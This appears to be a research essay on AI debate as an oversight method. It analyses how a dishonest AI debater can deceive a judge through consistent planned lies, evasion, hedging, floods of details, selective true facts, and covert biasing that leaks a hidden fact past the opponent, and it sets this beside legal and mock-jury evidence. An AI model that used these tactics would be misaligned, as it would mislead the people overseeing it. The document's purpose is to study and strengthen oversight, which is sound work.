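Suppose each pair of details in an account independently has a 2% chance of containing a contradiction that the opponent can show. An account with five details would then contain at least one such contradiction about 18% of the time, and an account with ten about 60% of the time. If each detail instead had a 2% chance of conflicting with outside evidence, the risk would be about 10% for five details and 18% for ten. The risk of contradiction could therefore deter long embellishments even when outside evidence is scarce.

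Checking details only in pairs can also miss contradictions. A liar might say that the neighbour left the office at two, got home at three and has a journey that takes two hours. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. Ten details contain 120 groups of three that could conflict in this way.

Most of these combinations cannot produce a contradiction, however. The colour of the neighbour's coat, for example, has no bearing on the make of the car. The formula counts all the combinations that could be checked, so it does not show how many contradictions to expect. The honest debater gets more from asking about details that constrain each other, such as times and distances, than from collecting as many details as possible.

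True details cannot contradict one another, because they all describe the same events. This gives the honest debater an advantage, but a liar can gain some of it by mixing false details with true ones. If one of ten details is false, only nine of the 45 pairs of details include it, so only those nine could contain a contradiction. With two false details, 17 pairs could. A liar who changes one fact in a true account therefore gives the opponent far fewer chances to find a contradiction than one who invents the whole account.

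Planning helps the liar even more. If it works out the times, the route and the weather before the debate, and its copies can all see this plan, they can give matching answers to any question the plan covers. The opponent then has to find a question that the liar did not prepare for. Even then, the copies may well invent the same answer because they have the same training and the same input, whereas two human witnesses in separate rooms would each have to guess what the other will invent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say only that independent copies "may have more difficulty lying", since their answers have to agree.

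Barnes and colleagues would reply that a consistent story still contains a flaw. That argument is strong for the questions they used. A wrong answer in physics or arithmetic conflicts with facts and rules that both debaters accept, so a liar who spells out every step must get at least one of them wrong. If a liar claims there are five primes up to 10, two of them between 5 and 10, a copy of the liar has to say whether that range includes 5. If it does, the liar has counted 5 twice, and if it doesn't, the range contains only one prime, 7.

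A false story about a parcel is different because it can be logically and physically possible. A neighbour wearing a grey coat could have taken the parcel at three o'clock. If the liar plans well, the story's only flaw is that it did not happen. Cross-examination can then commit the liar to one version of the story, but the honest debater needs evidence from outside the story to refute it.

### Refusing to answer

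A liar can also avoid committing to anything. Barnes and colleagues imagine a debater who is asked whether it agrees with a claim C and replies that the claim "is framed in the wrong way". They argue that this debater should not then be able to use C in its argument, because the opponent can show the judge its refusal. A liar therefore has to claim something specific to make a case.

This rule does little harm to honest debaters, while a rule that punished every refusal would be much harsher. Some questions have a false premise. Barnes and Christiano give the example of asking whether "The King of France is bald" is true, when France has no king. An honest debater who rejects such a question loses only the right to rely on a claim it didn't need.

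The rule also works for details that the liar has stated outright. A copy that has just said the theft happened at three o'clock cannot easily decline to say whether it did. If it does decline, the judge should ignore the detail. But the liar can give up an embellishment and keep the rest of the argument, because its answer does not depend on that detail. The liar then loses only the persuasion the detail would have added, provided the judge can disregard what it has already read.

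The rule is weaker against details that the liar merely suggests. The liar might say that the neighbour lost his job last week and that the parcel contained an expensive watch. Both statements may be true, and the judge will probably infer a motive that makes the accusation more convincing. If the honest debater asks whether the neighbour stole the watch for money, a copy can reply that it would not want to speculate. The liar can then no longer rely on that motive, but it never needed to state it.

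Barnes and Christiano encountered a similar problem, in which every claim was correct but the overall impression was misleading. They let the debaters also dispute, in each round, which answer was better given everything said so far. The honest debater could then answer the insinuation by arguing that losing a job is poor evidence of theft, but would have to spend part of the debate explaining something the liar never said.

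A liar can also hedge, since "the neighbour probably came home at three" is not necessarily a lie if the neighbour came home at five. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that the opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstates their confidence in it. The judge then has to decide whether a stated confidence of 70% was too high, which is harder than deciding whether the neighbour was at home.

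Barnes and colleagues accept that their reply may not be enough. They write that "it seems possible that there's a dishonest strategy that breaks it", probably by combining evasion with inconsistency. To see how the combination could help, suppose each copy evades the question 80% of the time and otherwise gives one of two conflicting answers with equal probability. In ten tries, the honest debater would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one definite answer, but only a 41% chance of getting both. Without the evasion, it would get both more than 99% of the time.

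One definite answer may still be enough to expose the liar if it later says something different in the main debate. Otherwise, the honest debater can show mostly evasive replies, which the judge has to recognise as evasive. In the iceberg debate, a copy might say that "displacement" refers neither to the ice alone nor to the ice and air together. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater could rephrase the question to meet the objection and, if the copy still refused to answer, quote the exchange as proof of bad faith. But "displacement" has other reasonable meanings, including one based on the iceberg's weight, so a judge who does not know the physics may be unable to tell a sincere objection from a dodge.

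## Choosing one detail to challenge when the judge's time is short

A debater who commits to a story with twenty details gives the opponent up to twenty claims to attack. The judge may have time to hear only a few of the attacks, because refuting a detail that took one sentence to invent can take several minutes. In theory, a liar still can't win by making more claims than the judge has time to hear refuted, because the opponent chooses which claim to attack and may need to attack only one.

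### Halving the dispute

In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues describe, each challenge halves the range in dispute. The table shows every round of the earlier example, in which the liar claims there are 26 primes up to 100 instead of 25.

| Disputed range | Liar's count | Count for lower half | Count for upper half | Opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 | 11 | 51–100 |
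| 51–100 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 91 |

When the dispute reaches 91, the liar has given 13 figures, and the judge has done six additions and has one number left to check. The opponent could ignore one of the two halves in every round, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong too. If both are wrong, the opponent can dispute either.

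A range of *N* numbers takes at most log₂ *N* challenges, rounded up. A range of 100 takes at most 7 and a range of 1,048,576 takes at most 20, so a range about ten thousand times longer needs only 13 more. Irving and colleagues argue that debaters can shorten many other long arguments too. Most are long because they cover many separate points, and a debate can follow just one of them. Debaters can halve a single long sequence of steps as they would a count.

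Even so, 20 challenges at two minutes each would take 40 minutes.

### One challenge to a complete record

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits (zeros and ones) the judge must read, whether from the question or the debate.

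Their method applies to any computation made up of simple steps called gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for instance, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The debate then runs as follows:

1. One debater writes down the output of every gate.
2. The other names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, its claimed output and its two inputs, and checks whether the output is right.

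If the final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, since correct gates would have produced the correct answer. If the first debater made no mistakes, every challenge fails. With *s* gates, the judge needs log₂ *s* bits to read which gate the challenger named and three more to check it, so the total is at most

log₂ *s* + 3.

This gives 13 bits for 1,024 steps and 23 bits for 1,048,576, so if the liar makes its account about a thousand times longer, the judge has to read only ten more bits.

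In the prime-counting example, the liar could write a running total after each number. The total would go from 24 to 25 at 91, and the opponent would point there straight away. This saves the judge time by taking one challenge instead of six, but it makes the debate much longer because the liar has to write out the whole count first.

The judge needs the challenger to point out the mistake. If only one gate in a record of 1,048,576 is wrong, a judge who checks one at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Even with two debaters to help, choosing at random what to read reduces the judge's reading very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the answer depends on all *n* bits of a question, a judge who chooses randomly what to read and errs at most a third of the time must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

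The main theorem extends the method to every question that a debate can settle with a judge of reasonable computing power. Such a judge may need a long procedure to decide who won, but a debater can also write out that procedure, and the opponent can point to a mistake in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method guarantees a number of queries that depends on how many steps the computation takes. For a question one million bits long, the judge may need about 43 queries if the number of steps is the square of the question's length. Their conclusion that such a question needs only around 20, however complex it is, is too optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum when every bit of the question matters. Forty-three is still very few, although a human judge reads sentences, so bits do not translate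 directly into minutes.

### Steps that need human judgement

Few real questions break down into logic gates. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider tasks such as drafting a contract, where every passage has to be right by human standards but nobody has time to read them all. Their cross-examination theorem covers work that a debater can set out in *T* steps, some of which depend on human judgement. One debater writes out all the steps. The other names one step that it says is wrong and the earlier material that step depends on. The judge reads only that step and that material, then checks the step, asking a person if necessary.

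The number of human judgements therefore does not grow with *T*, and the judge's time grows only with the logarithm of *T*. Cross-examination lets the judge look up one part of the record without reading the rest. For debates without cross-examination, the 2023 paper uses a version of the halving procedure in which the judge has to read a full description of the state of the work at about log₂ *T* points.

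Under the 2023 theorem, the honest debater also needs only slightly more effort than it takes to do the task once, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The 2026 results instead allow both debaters unlimited computing power.

People often disagree about a judgement, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which the debater predicts how people would judge. Suppose a debater is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent disputes that prediction, human raters examine the study. The debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

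The number of ratings again does not depend on the length of the review, but it can be enormous. It depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's opinions. Suppose that changing the probability of each judgement by one percentage point could change the probability of the final answer by at most one point. With the constants in the published proof, the judge would then need about 20 million ratings to settle one dispute. The proof does not show that collecting so many ratings would be practical.

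### What the results assume

Under these results, the challenger can defeat a flood of claims only by finding an error. In the 2026 paper, the challenger can always find one because the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the 2023 paper, the honest debater finds it by redoing the work. Neither result helps against an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to contain an error that neither debater can locate.

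The judge must also be able to check a step on its own. Irving and colleagues describe a simulation where this fails because each step includes some random noise. A liar can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. A story can have the same problem. If the neighbour happened to be home early, to have left the gate open and to be carrying a large bag, each coincidence may be believable even if all three together are not.

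Finally, a debater has to lose the debate for any wrong step, even one that doesn't affect the answer. This rule doesn't hurt an honest debater in the theorems, because that debater never makes a mistake. But a real debater that got each step right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,000 steps without an error in only about 37% of debates. A judge might also reasonably doubt that a trivial slip refutes the answer.

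Nobody has established how well the theory describes debates between actual AI systems. The 2026 paper lists as an open problem whether debates between language models need as few queries as the theorems predict.

### One refutation or a reply to everything

Under Irving and colleagues' rule that one refuted argument loses the debate, a liar has little to gain from making many arguments. But in competitive debates between people, a side that does not answer an argument has "dropped" it, and judges usually count it as conceded. Judges who follow the *General Debate Judge Guide* treat a dropped argument as valid even if they disagree with it. This rewards speakers for making as many arguments as possible, and some talk very fast to fit more in.

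Suppose a speaker needs ten seconds to make a claim and an opponent needs two minutes to refute it. If each has ten minutes, the speaker can make 60 claims and the opponent can refute five. If unanswered claims count as conceded, the other 55 stand. If one refutation is enough to win, the opponent needs only two of the ten minutes.

Under the one-refutation rule, extra false details can help the opponent. Suppose each false detail independently has a 10% chance of being one the opponent can refute in two minutes. A story with five false details has a 41% chance of containing at least one such detail, and a story with twenty has an 88% chance. The opponent may take longer to search through twenty details, but the judge still only has to hear a two-minute refutation.

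Some competitive debaters object to rewarding the number of arguments made. In a discussion on the debate blog decorabilia (2011), one writer quoted a guide's instruction to judges to decide debates on the central questions "rather than on insignificant dropped arguments". Another replied that both lay and experienced judges in their area generally treated a dropped argument as conceded.

The one-refutation rule needs protection against dishonest challengers, who could use up the judge's time by disputing one true claim after another. Irving and colleagues suggest a remedy in their example of a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the proof is wrong and Lemma 23.8 is its *first* mistake, which commits her to accepting everything before it. If Bob shows that the lemma follows from earlier results, she loses and cannot move on to another objection.

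The rule also works poorly for answers that rest on several separate pieces of evidence. If three witnesses saw the neighbour take the parcel, discrediting one still leaves two. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debater summarise how the evidence fits together, so that the opponent can challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces combine simply, such as by addition, but are unsure whether it works in general.

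### The limit on disproving side details in court

Courts are short of time too, so common-law judges restrict which details a lawyer may disprove. The restriction applies to collateral facts, which matter to the case only because getting them wrong makes a witness less believable. A lawyer may ask a witness about such a fact but generally cannot call other evidence to show that the answer is false.

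The law professor Stewart, in *The Collateral Facts Bar*, uses a Canadian case to show what can happen when a judge does not apply the rule. A man on trial for mortgage fraud denied ever presenting himself as a chartered accountant. The prosecution called his ex-wife, who had found a document that described him as one. The defence then called two people who had prepared the document, who said they had only assumed he was an accountant and that he had corrected them and refused to sign it. Three witnesses had now testified about something unrelated to the mortgage. The trial judge disbelieved the man and convicted him, but he won a new trial because the judge should not have let the prosecution contradict his denial.

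The rule saves time but leaves some false details uncorrected. In the High Court of Australia's *Goldsmith v Sandilands* (2002), a policeman had sued a colleague, claiming that the colleague's driving had injured him. The colleague replied that he had collected the policeman from an indoor cricket arena a few days earlier, and that the policeman had complained then of hurting his back. The colleague's own lawyer pressed him to describe the street, probably to make his evidence "more credible", as the Chief Justice put it. The colleague said he was guessing, and named a street about three kilometres from the real arena.

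The trial judge refused to let the policeman reopen his case to prove where the arena was. A lower appeal court thought the judge should have heard the evidence, but did not believe it would have changed the result. The High Court dismissed the policeman's appeal because being wrong about the street did not show that the conversation never took place.

An earlier case, which the High Court discussed in *Goldsmith*, shows how strict the rule can be. A man who said he had seen an accident explained that he was nearby because he had been to the bank for a Major Jarvie. The other side wanted to call the bank manager to say that the Major's account had no transactions that day. In 1940 the High Court ruled, by three votes to two, that the manager could not give this evidence. The dissenting judges thought that whether the man went to the bank affected how likely he was to have been at the scene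 at all.

The rule does not stop collateral details from persuading people. A court might well treat the detail about snacks in Bell and Loftus's mock trial as collateral, yet it could strongly influence the jurors' verdicts.

Courts do let lawyers disprove some details that affect a witness's credibility. Lawyers can show that the witness was biased, could not have seen the event or had earlier given a different account of it. Questioning separate copies of an AI debater produces the last kind of evidence. Stewart would also let lawyers disprove what the legal scholar Charles McCormick called the linchpin of a story, a detail that a witness who was really there could not have got wrong.

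Some judges and scholars would prefer to drop these categories and weigh the value of each piece of evidence against the time it would take. Stewart argues that this would encourage the disputes the rule is meant to prevent. A debate can manage the problem more easily by giving each side a fixed amount of time, so that a challenger with ten minutes has its own reasons not to use two of them on a detail like the name of a street.

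### A procedure for picking the challenge

The challenger needs a detail that is false, that it can show to be false in the time available, and that matters to the answer. These can be expressed as three probabilities:

- *c* is how certain the challenger is that the detail is false.
- *s* is the chance of showing this to the judge in time, if it is false.
- *m* is the chance that the judge then rejects the answer.

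The chance that a challenge wins the debate is *c* × *s* × *m*. The challenger can use it as follows:

1. Set aside every detail that is probably true or that the challenger cannot contradict without guessing.
2. Group the details that depend on the same claim, and keep the best target from each group.
3. Estimate *c*, *s* and *m* for each remaining detail and multiply them.
4. Start with the highest score, and tell the judge in advance why the answer depends on that detail.
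5. After each challenge, revise the scores and decide whether another is worth the time.

Suppose a dishonest debater supports the answer "the neighbour stole the parcel" with twenty details. The judge has ten minutes for challenges and each takes two, so the honest debater can make at most five. It sets aside fourteen details and scores the other six. The estimates are invented for illustration.

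| Detail | Evidence against it | *c* | *s* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour was at the door at three | Dentist's appointment record | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| A witness saw him with the parcel | The witness saw only a brown box | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| His car was parked outside | Garage receipt | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| It was raining | Weather record | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
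| He was short of money | Partial bank records | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| He wore a grey coat | A friend's vague memory | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The honest debater can refute the rain most easily and with the most certainty, but doing so would probably achieve nothing. The dentist's record is a much better choice because the neighbour could not have been in both places at three. It does not guarantee a win, since the liar might say the theft happened later.

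If the challenges succeed or fail independently, an opponent who challenges only the dentist's record wins 53% of the time. Adding the witness and the car raises this to 69%. Adding the rain and the money takes another four minutes and raises it only to 72%. That time could be better spent on the dentist's record. If two extra minutes there, perhaps used to show that the appointment was not cancelled, raised *s* from 0.80 to 0.95, the opponent would win about 76% of the time with the first three challenges, which would take only eight minutes in total. An opponent who picked five of the twenty details at random would win less than 25% of the time, even if some of the unchallenged details were false.

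The time for each challenge has to include the liar's reply. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters recommending holidays. One says a trip to Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. This seems decisive until the other debater points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If a challenger uses the whole two minutes, the judge cannot tell whether the liar had a good answer.

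The score also leaves out the risk that a failed challenge will make the judge trust the liar more, so the challenger should be reluctant to spend spare time on weak targets such as the grey coat.

A liar who expects this procedure will try to use only false details with low scores. If the best five each scored 0.02, challenging all of them would win less than 10% of the time. The honest debater would probably do better to spend the ten minutes on evidence about who took the parcel.

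## Deciding what a refuted detail shows about the answer

The challenger's score includes *m*, the chance that the judge rejects the answer after the challenger refutes a detail. One false detail makes the account as a whole false, but the answer may still be true. How much the detail should count against the answer depends on its role in the argument.

### Three roles of a detail

Suppose a debater claims that the neighbour stole the parcel. In this account, the neighbour was at home that afternoon and took the parcel from the doorstep, wearing a grey coat. The debater adds three pieces of evidence: a witness saw him carrying a box, the parcel's wrapping was in his bin, and he later tried to sell a watch like the one inside. These details have three different roles:

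- Being at home is a load-bearing step. If the neighbour was abroad, he cannot have taken the parcel.
- The witness, the wrapping and the watch are independent supports. Each makes the answer more likely, and the others still count if one turns out to be false.
- The coat is decoration. The neighbour could have stolen the parcel in a coat of any colour.

The judge can tell which role a detail has by asking how probable the answer would be if the detail were false. This probability is close to zero for a load-bearing step, unchanged for decoration, and somewhere in between for an independent support.

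Say the judge starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and each of the three supports doubles the odds that the neighbour is the thief. With all three, the odds are 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If the opponent shows that the wrapping was never in the bin, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second support is lost, they fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. This calculation treats a refuted support as if nobody had mentioned it. Proof that the wrapping was not there may also count slightly against the accusation, because a thief has to throw the wrapping away somewhere.

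This works only if the supports are independent. If the same witness reported all three, proof that the witness invented one would cast doubt on the others. How much a detail matters also depends on the question. The coat would be essential if the judge had to decide what the thief was wearing.

### A strict rule and a weighing rule

Under a strict rule, any proven falsehood loses the debate. Under a weighing rule, a falsehood counts only as far as it changes the probability that the answer is right. If the debater gets the colour of the neighbour's coat wrong and the opponent proves it was blue, the debater loses under the strict rule, but a judge using the weighing rule may still think the neighbour is probably the thief.

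The strict rule is easier to apply because the judge does not have to work out each detail's role. It also stops a debater from claiming afterwards that the false part never mattered.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used a form of the weighing rule. Judges ended each debate by giving a probability for each answer, and a debater's score was

log₂(the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer).

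A debater scores −0.17 if the judge gives the debater's answer a probability of 89%, and −1 if the judge gives it 50%. Judges were scored by the same formula, using the probability they gave the correct answer, with a penalty of 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. This rewards judges for reporting what they believe. They were right in 84% of debates between people, but the experiment did not test a strict rule for comparison.

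The weighing rule may not deter decoration. If refuting a decoration removes only the persuasion it added, the liar should include it unless the opponent is certain to refute it.

For this reason, Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish behaviour that the other debater has shown to be misleading, even if the result does not answer the original question. This makes most sense during training, when the results of many debates shape how the system behaves and one wrong verdict matters little. It makes less sense for someone who needs the answer to a particular question.

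### False in one thing, false in everything

Courts have long faced the same choice. Under the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (false in one thing, false in everything), a court had to disbelieve all testimony from a witness who lied about a material fact. The reasoning was that witnesses lose the presumption of truthfulness once they prove capable of perjury. The maxim was narrower than a strict rule for debate, because it did not cover innocent mistakes or immaterial details.

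As Chief Justice of Pakistan, Asif Saeed Khan Khosa traced the maxim's history in *Notice to Police Constable Khizar Hayat Son of Hadait Ullah* (2019). Lawyers relied on it in English treason trials of the late seventeenth century. By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling juries that they could entirely disbelieve a witness who had lied about one thing, but did not have to. In 1822, the US Supreme Court still described the rule as binding.

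In Khosa's own case, other testimony depended on the refuted detail. A police constable testified that he had seen a killing in a village, and the trial court sentenced a man to death. Police records showed that the constable had been on duty in Lahore, hundreds of miles away. The victim's brother had testified that he was at the scene because he was walking the constable to a bus stop, so the records also undermined his reason for being there. Khosa's court disbelieved both men and acquitted the accused.

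Khosa also discusses an earlier case, from 1951, that turned out differently. The Lahore High Court found that witnesses to five murders had named two men who were not there. The court said it would have acquitted all the accused if nothing else had clearly shown that the witnesses saw the murders. But it refused to apply the maxim automatically, and later Pakistani courts treated the maxim as inapplicable to criminal cases. Khosa thought this had "encouraged and emboldened witnesses" to lie. His argument for the strict rule was therefore about deterrence and did not depend on every liar being wrong about the main point.

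The American judge Richard Posner (2007), writing for a federal appeals court in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, called the maxim discredited. An immigration judge had rejected the asylum claim of a man who said that the authorities in Cameroon had repeatedly arrested and tortured him for his politics. Posner criticised the immigration judge for not separating material lies from "innocent mistakes, trivial inconsistencies, and harmless exaggerations". If the man had been arrested three times instead of six, he might still have good reason to fear returning.

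Some of the supposed falsehoods were not even errors. The man had written "die heart" for "diehard", and the same spelling appeared in a supporting affidavit, so the immigration judge suspected him of forging the affidavit. Posner pointed out that "die heart" is a common variant in Cameroon. Under a strict rule, an honest debater could lose because the judge made a mistake like this.

Posner left open whether the man was telling the truth. Other inconsistencies might have justified disbelieving him, so the court ordered a new hearing. The maxim still has some force in American law. In *Li v. Holder*, another appeals court held that material inconsistencies about one part of an asylum case could justify disbelieving the applicant about another part.

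### How mock jurors treat contradicted details

People do not always keep a witness's credibility separate from the verdict. In *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995) showed 100 students a video of a bank teller testifying about a robbery. In three of the four versions, a lawyer made her admit that she had given different answers before. Her central contradictions were mostly about the robber's appearance, such as the colour of his jacket, while the peripheral ones were about details such as his car and whether a security guard was present.

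| Contradictions | Voted to convict | Witness's credibility (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 3.12 |
| Peripheral only | 20% | 1.88 |
| Central only | 12% | 1.96 |
| Both | 8% | 0.88 |

Peripheral contradictions damaged the teller's credibility as much as central ones, but only the central ones had a statistically significant effect on verdicts. With 25 people in each group, the drop from 32% to 20% is a difference of three people, so peripheral contradictions may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

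*Effects of inconsistencies in eyewitness testimony on mock-juror decisionmaking* (Berman, 1995) describes a larger experiment, in which 300 people were shown a fuller version of the trial. This time the lawyer questioned the teller about four details, including whether the robber wore a gold chain. When she was consistent, 69% voted to convict, and when she contradicted herself, only 20% did. When the lawyer pointed out that she had not mentioned these details before the trial, 37% voted to convict. An opponent may therefore be able to make a late embellishment look suspicious without refuting it, although an honest witness can also remember something late.

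Berman reviews two earlier experiments that found no significant effect of inconsistency on verdicts. In one, the witness contradicted herself only about the criminal's hair colour. All these studies involved witnesses who changed their accounts, so they are a better guide to cross-examining copies of a debater than to refuting a detail with outside evidence.

The jurors may also have been wrong to lose trust. Given the findings by Wells and Leippe that Bell cites, a mistake about the car may be a poor reason to doubt a witness's memory of a face.

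### Mistakes by honest debaters

Honest debaters also get details wrong. If each detail independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an honest account of *n* details has no errors with probability

0.98ⁿ.

An honest debater who gives 30 details has about a 55% chance of getting them all right. If the opponent can prove any error, that debater will lose about 45% of debates under the strict rule, even with the right answer every time. With five details, the loss rate is about 10%. The rule therefore encourages honest debaters to leave out true details that would have helped the judge.

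An honest debater loses much less often under the strict rule if errors are hard to prove. If the opponent can prove only one error in ten, the honest debater with 30 details loses about 6% of debates. A dishonest debater whose details are false 20% of the time would lose about 45% in the same conditions, nearly eight times as often.

A judge using the weighing rule can work out how much one error should count with Bayes' rule:

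odds of dishonesty after the error = odds before × P(error if dishonest)/P(error if honest).

When the experimenter assigns the sides, exactly one debater defends the wrong answer, so evidence that a debater is dishonest is also evidence against its answer. Suppose the judge starts undecided, each debater gives 30 details, and the error rates are again 2% and 20%. The table shows that similar discoveries can lead to very different conclusions.

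| What the judge learns | Chance if honest | Chance if dishonest | Probability of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail picked at random is false | 2% | 20% | 91% |
| The opponent can prove any error and proves at least one | 45% | 99.9% | 69% |
| The opponent can prove one error in ten and proves at least one | 6% | 45% | 89% |
| The opponent checks all 30, and exactly one is false | 33% | 0.9% | 3% |

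An error in a detail chosen at random is strong evidence, because an honest debater would rarely get that detail wrong. An error the opponent found by searching all 30 details is weaker evidence, because nearly half of honest accounts contain one. If the opponent checked everything and found exactly one error, the judge should think the debater is almost certainly honest, since a dishonest one would have made about six.

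That last result depends on the liar inventing a lot. If only 6% of the liar's details were false, exactly one error in 30 would leave the judge almost undecided, at 47%. Even so, the judge needs to know how many details the opponent checked, as well as how many were false. The opponent has no reason to volunteer this, but the debater can point to the details that passed the check. The judge could also choose a few details at random and ask the opponent to check those.

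The kind of error matters too. Someone recalling events from years ago may easily confuse 8 January with 28 January, as the asylum seeker did, but is less likely to forget being abroad. Errors that help the debater's case are also more suspicious. If half of an honest debater's errors help its side, and all of a liar's do, a helpful error in a randomly chosen detail raises the probability of dishonesty from 91% to 95%.

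The judge can combine this with the detail's role. In the parcel example, the judge thought the odds were 8 to 1 that the neighbour was the thief. An error found in a full search, as in the table's second row, divides those odds by about 2.2. If the false detail was the coat, the probability of theft falls from 89% to 78%. If it was the wrapping, the judge also loses one of the supports, and the probability falls to 65%. If the neighbour turns out to have been abroad, it falls to almost nothing. These figures assume that the judge has good evidence for the remaining supports. If the judge was taking the debater's word for them, the probabilities should fall further.

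A judge who only names the winner would still choose this debater after hearing that the coat was blue, so the false detail would not hurt the debater. If the debater's score depends on the judge's probability, as it did in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the drop from 89% to 78% lowers it from −0.17 to −0.35. A weighing rule can therefore deter a dishonest debater from adding detail, as long as the debater's reward depends on more than who wins.

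Debaters can also fail by leaving things out. In that experiment, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. A strict rule would not prevent these omissions, and could make them more common by encouraging honest debaters to say less.

### Stating confidence in each point

Irving and colleagues make an exception to their one-refutation rule for arguments that add up several sources of weak evidence. An honest debater might have ten clues, each with a 70% chance of being right. The debater would expect about three to be wrong, and the chance that all ten are right is less than 3%. Under a strict rule, this debater would almost certainly lose to an opponent who could prove any error, even though the clues together may make a strong case.

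One proposed remedy is for debaters to state their confidence in each point. A debater who gives 70% for each of ten clues has told the judge to expect some errors, so proof that one is false should not lose the debate. If the debater claimed to be 98% sure of each, three errors out of ten would be very damaging.

The formula for scoring debaters by the judge's probability could also score the confidence they state in each detail. A debater would lose log₂(1/*p*) points per detail, where *p* is the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. A debater who was 98% confident in a detail would lose 5.6 points if it was false and 0.03 if it was true. At 70% confidence, the losses would be 1.7 and 0.51 points.

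An honest debater who is right 98% of the time loses the least by saying so, an average of 0.14 points per detail. Claiming 70% would lose 0.54. A liar who is right 80% of the time would lose an average of 1.15 points per detail by claiming 98%, but only 0.72 by admitting to 80%. This scoring works only if someone can establish whether the scored details are true, which may be possible for only a few. The judge should choose those few, because an opponent would choose mainly the errors.

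Some evidence suggests that people already judge witnesses in a similar way. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that errors hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about them. In one of their experiments, described by the British Psychological Society, participants at first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants believed the less confident one more.

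An error about what a witness had done earlier on the day of the accident, a detail peripheral to the accident itself, changed which witness participants believed. In later experiments, also with opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether the witnesses had been justified in believing what they said. People may therefore be better at following a rule for weighing refuted details if each debater states its confidence, although the witnesses in these experiments were not trying to win by choosing how confident to sound.

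### Misleading with true details

A liar can avoid all these penalties by embellishing only with true details, which the opponent cannot refute. Suppose ten true facts point slightly towards the neighbour, each multiplying the odds of his guilt by 1.5, and ten others point away from him just as strongly. All twenty together should leave the judge undecided. If the liar mentions five of the first ten and the judge hears nothing else, the judge's probability that the neighbour is guilty rises to 88%.

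The opponent can also dispute whether a detail is relevant. Perhaps the neighbour and the thief were both wearing grey coats, but half the people on the street own one. To assess a true detail, the judge should compare how likely it would be if the neighbour were guilty with how likely it would be if the neighbour were innocent. If it would be equally likely either way, it should not affect the verdict, however vivid it is.

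The opponent can also dispute the framing by supplying the facts the liar left out. In this example, five facts that point away from the neighbour would bring the judge back to 50%. But this takes about as long as the liar's own presentation, whereas a single refutation can defeat a false account. The judge could also ask the liar for the best fact against its own answer. If a copy of the liar claims to know of none, the opponent can refute that claim.

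A dishonest debater can win by choosing which true details to show. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the liar won some debates by showing only genuine pixels. Irving and colleagues' instruction to punish misleading behaviour would also cover true details used to mislead, but the judge has to recognise that they are misleading.

### The freedom that honest rules leave

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study how much freedom a debater still has when the rules force it to be accurate and give the right answer. In their example, a debater could prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also suggests its owners neglected it. The judge only has to decide whether the bridge is unsafe, but the debate may also influence what the judge believes about neglect.

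In a simpler example, a program has to find any marked entry in a list. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in the first half if a hidden fact is true, and only a quarter if it is false. The program searches at random and reports the first marked entry it finds. Its answer is always correct, but an observer who started undecided and sees an entry from the first half should think the hidden fact is 75% likely. A program with access to the hidden fact could reveal more by searching one half more often.

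Their main result uses a version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate with cross-examination. At each step of a computation, the debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1. The opponent makes its own estimate and challenges the report if the two differ by too much. The debater can bias every report slightly, upward if a hidden fact is true and downward if it is false. If the bias is small enough, the opponent will almost never have grounds for a challenge, and the debater wins about as often as it would without the bias. But the bits produced over many steps gradually reveal the hidden fact.

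The permitted bias is very small. Suppose a change of one percentage point at each step can change the probability of the final answer by at most one point. The opponent then challenges differences of about 0.33 points, and the debater can safely add a bias of up to about 0.04 points. The information the theorem guarantees grows with the number of steps and the square of the bias, so with a bias this small it becomes substantial only after millions of steps.

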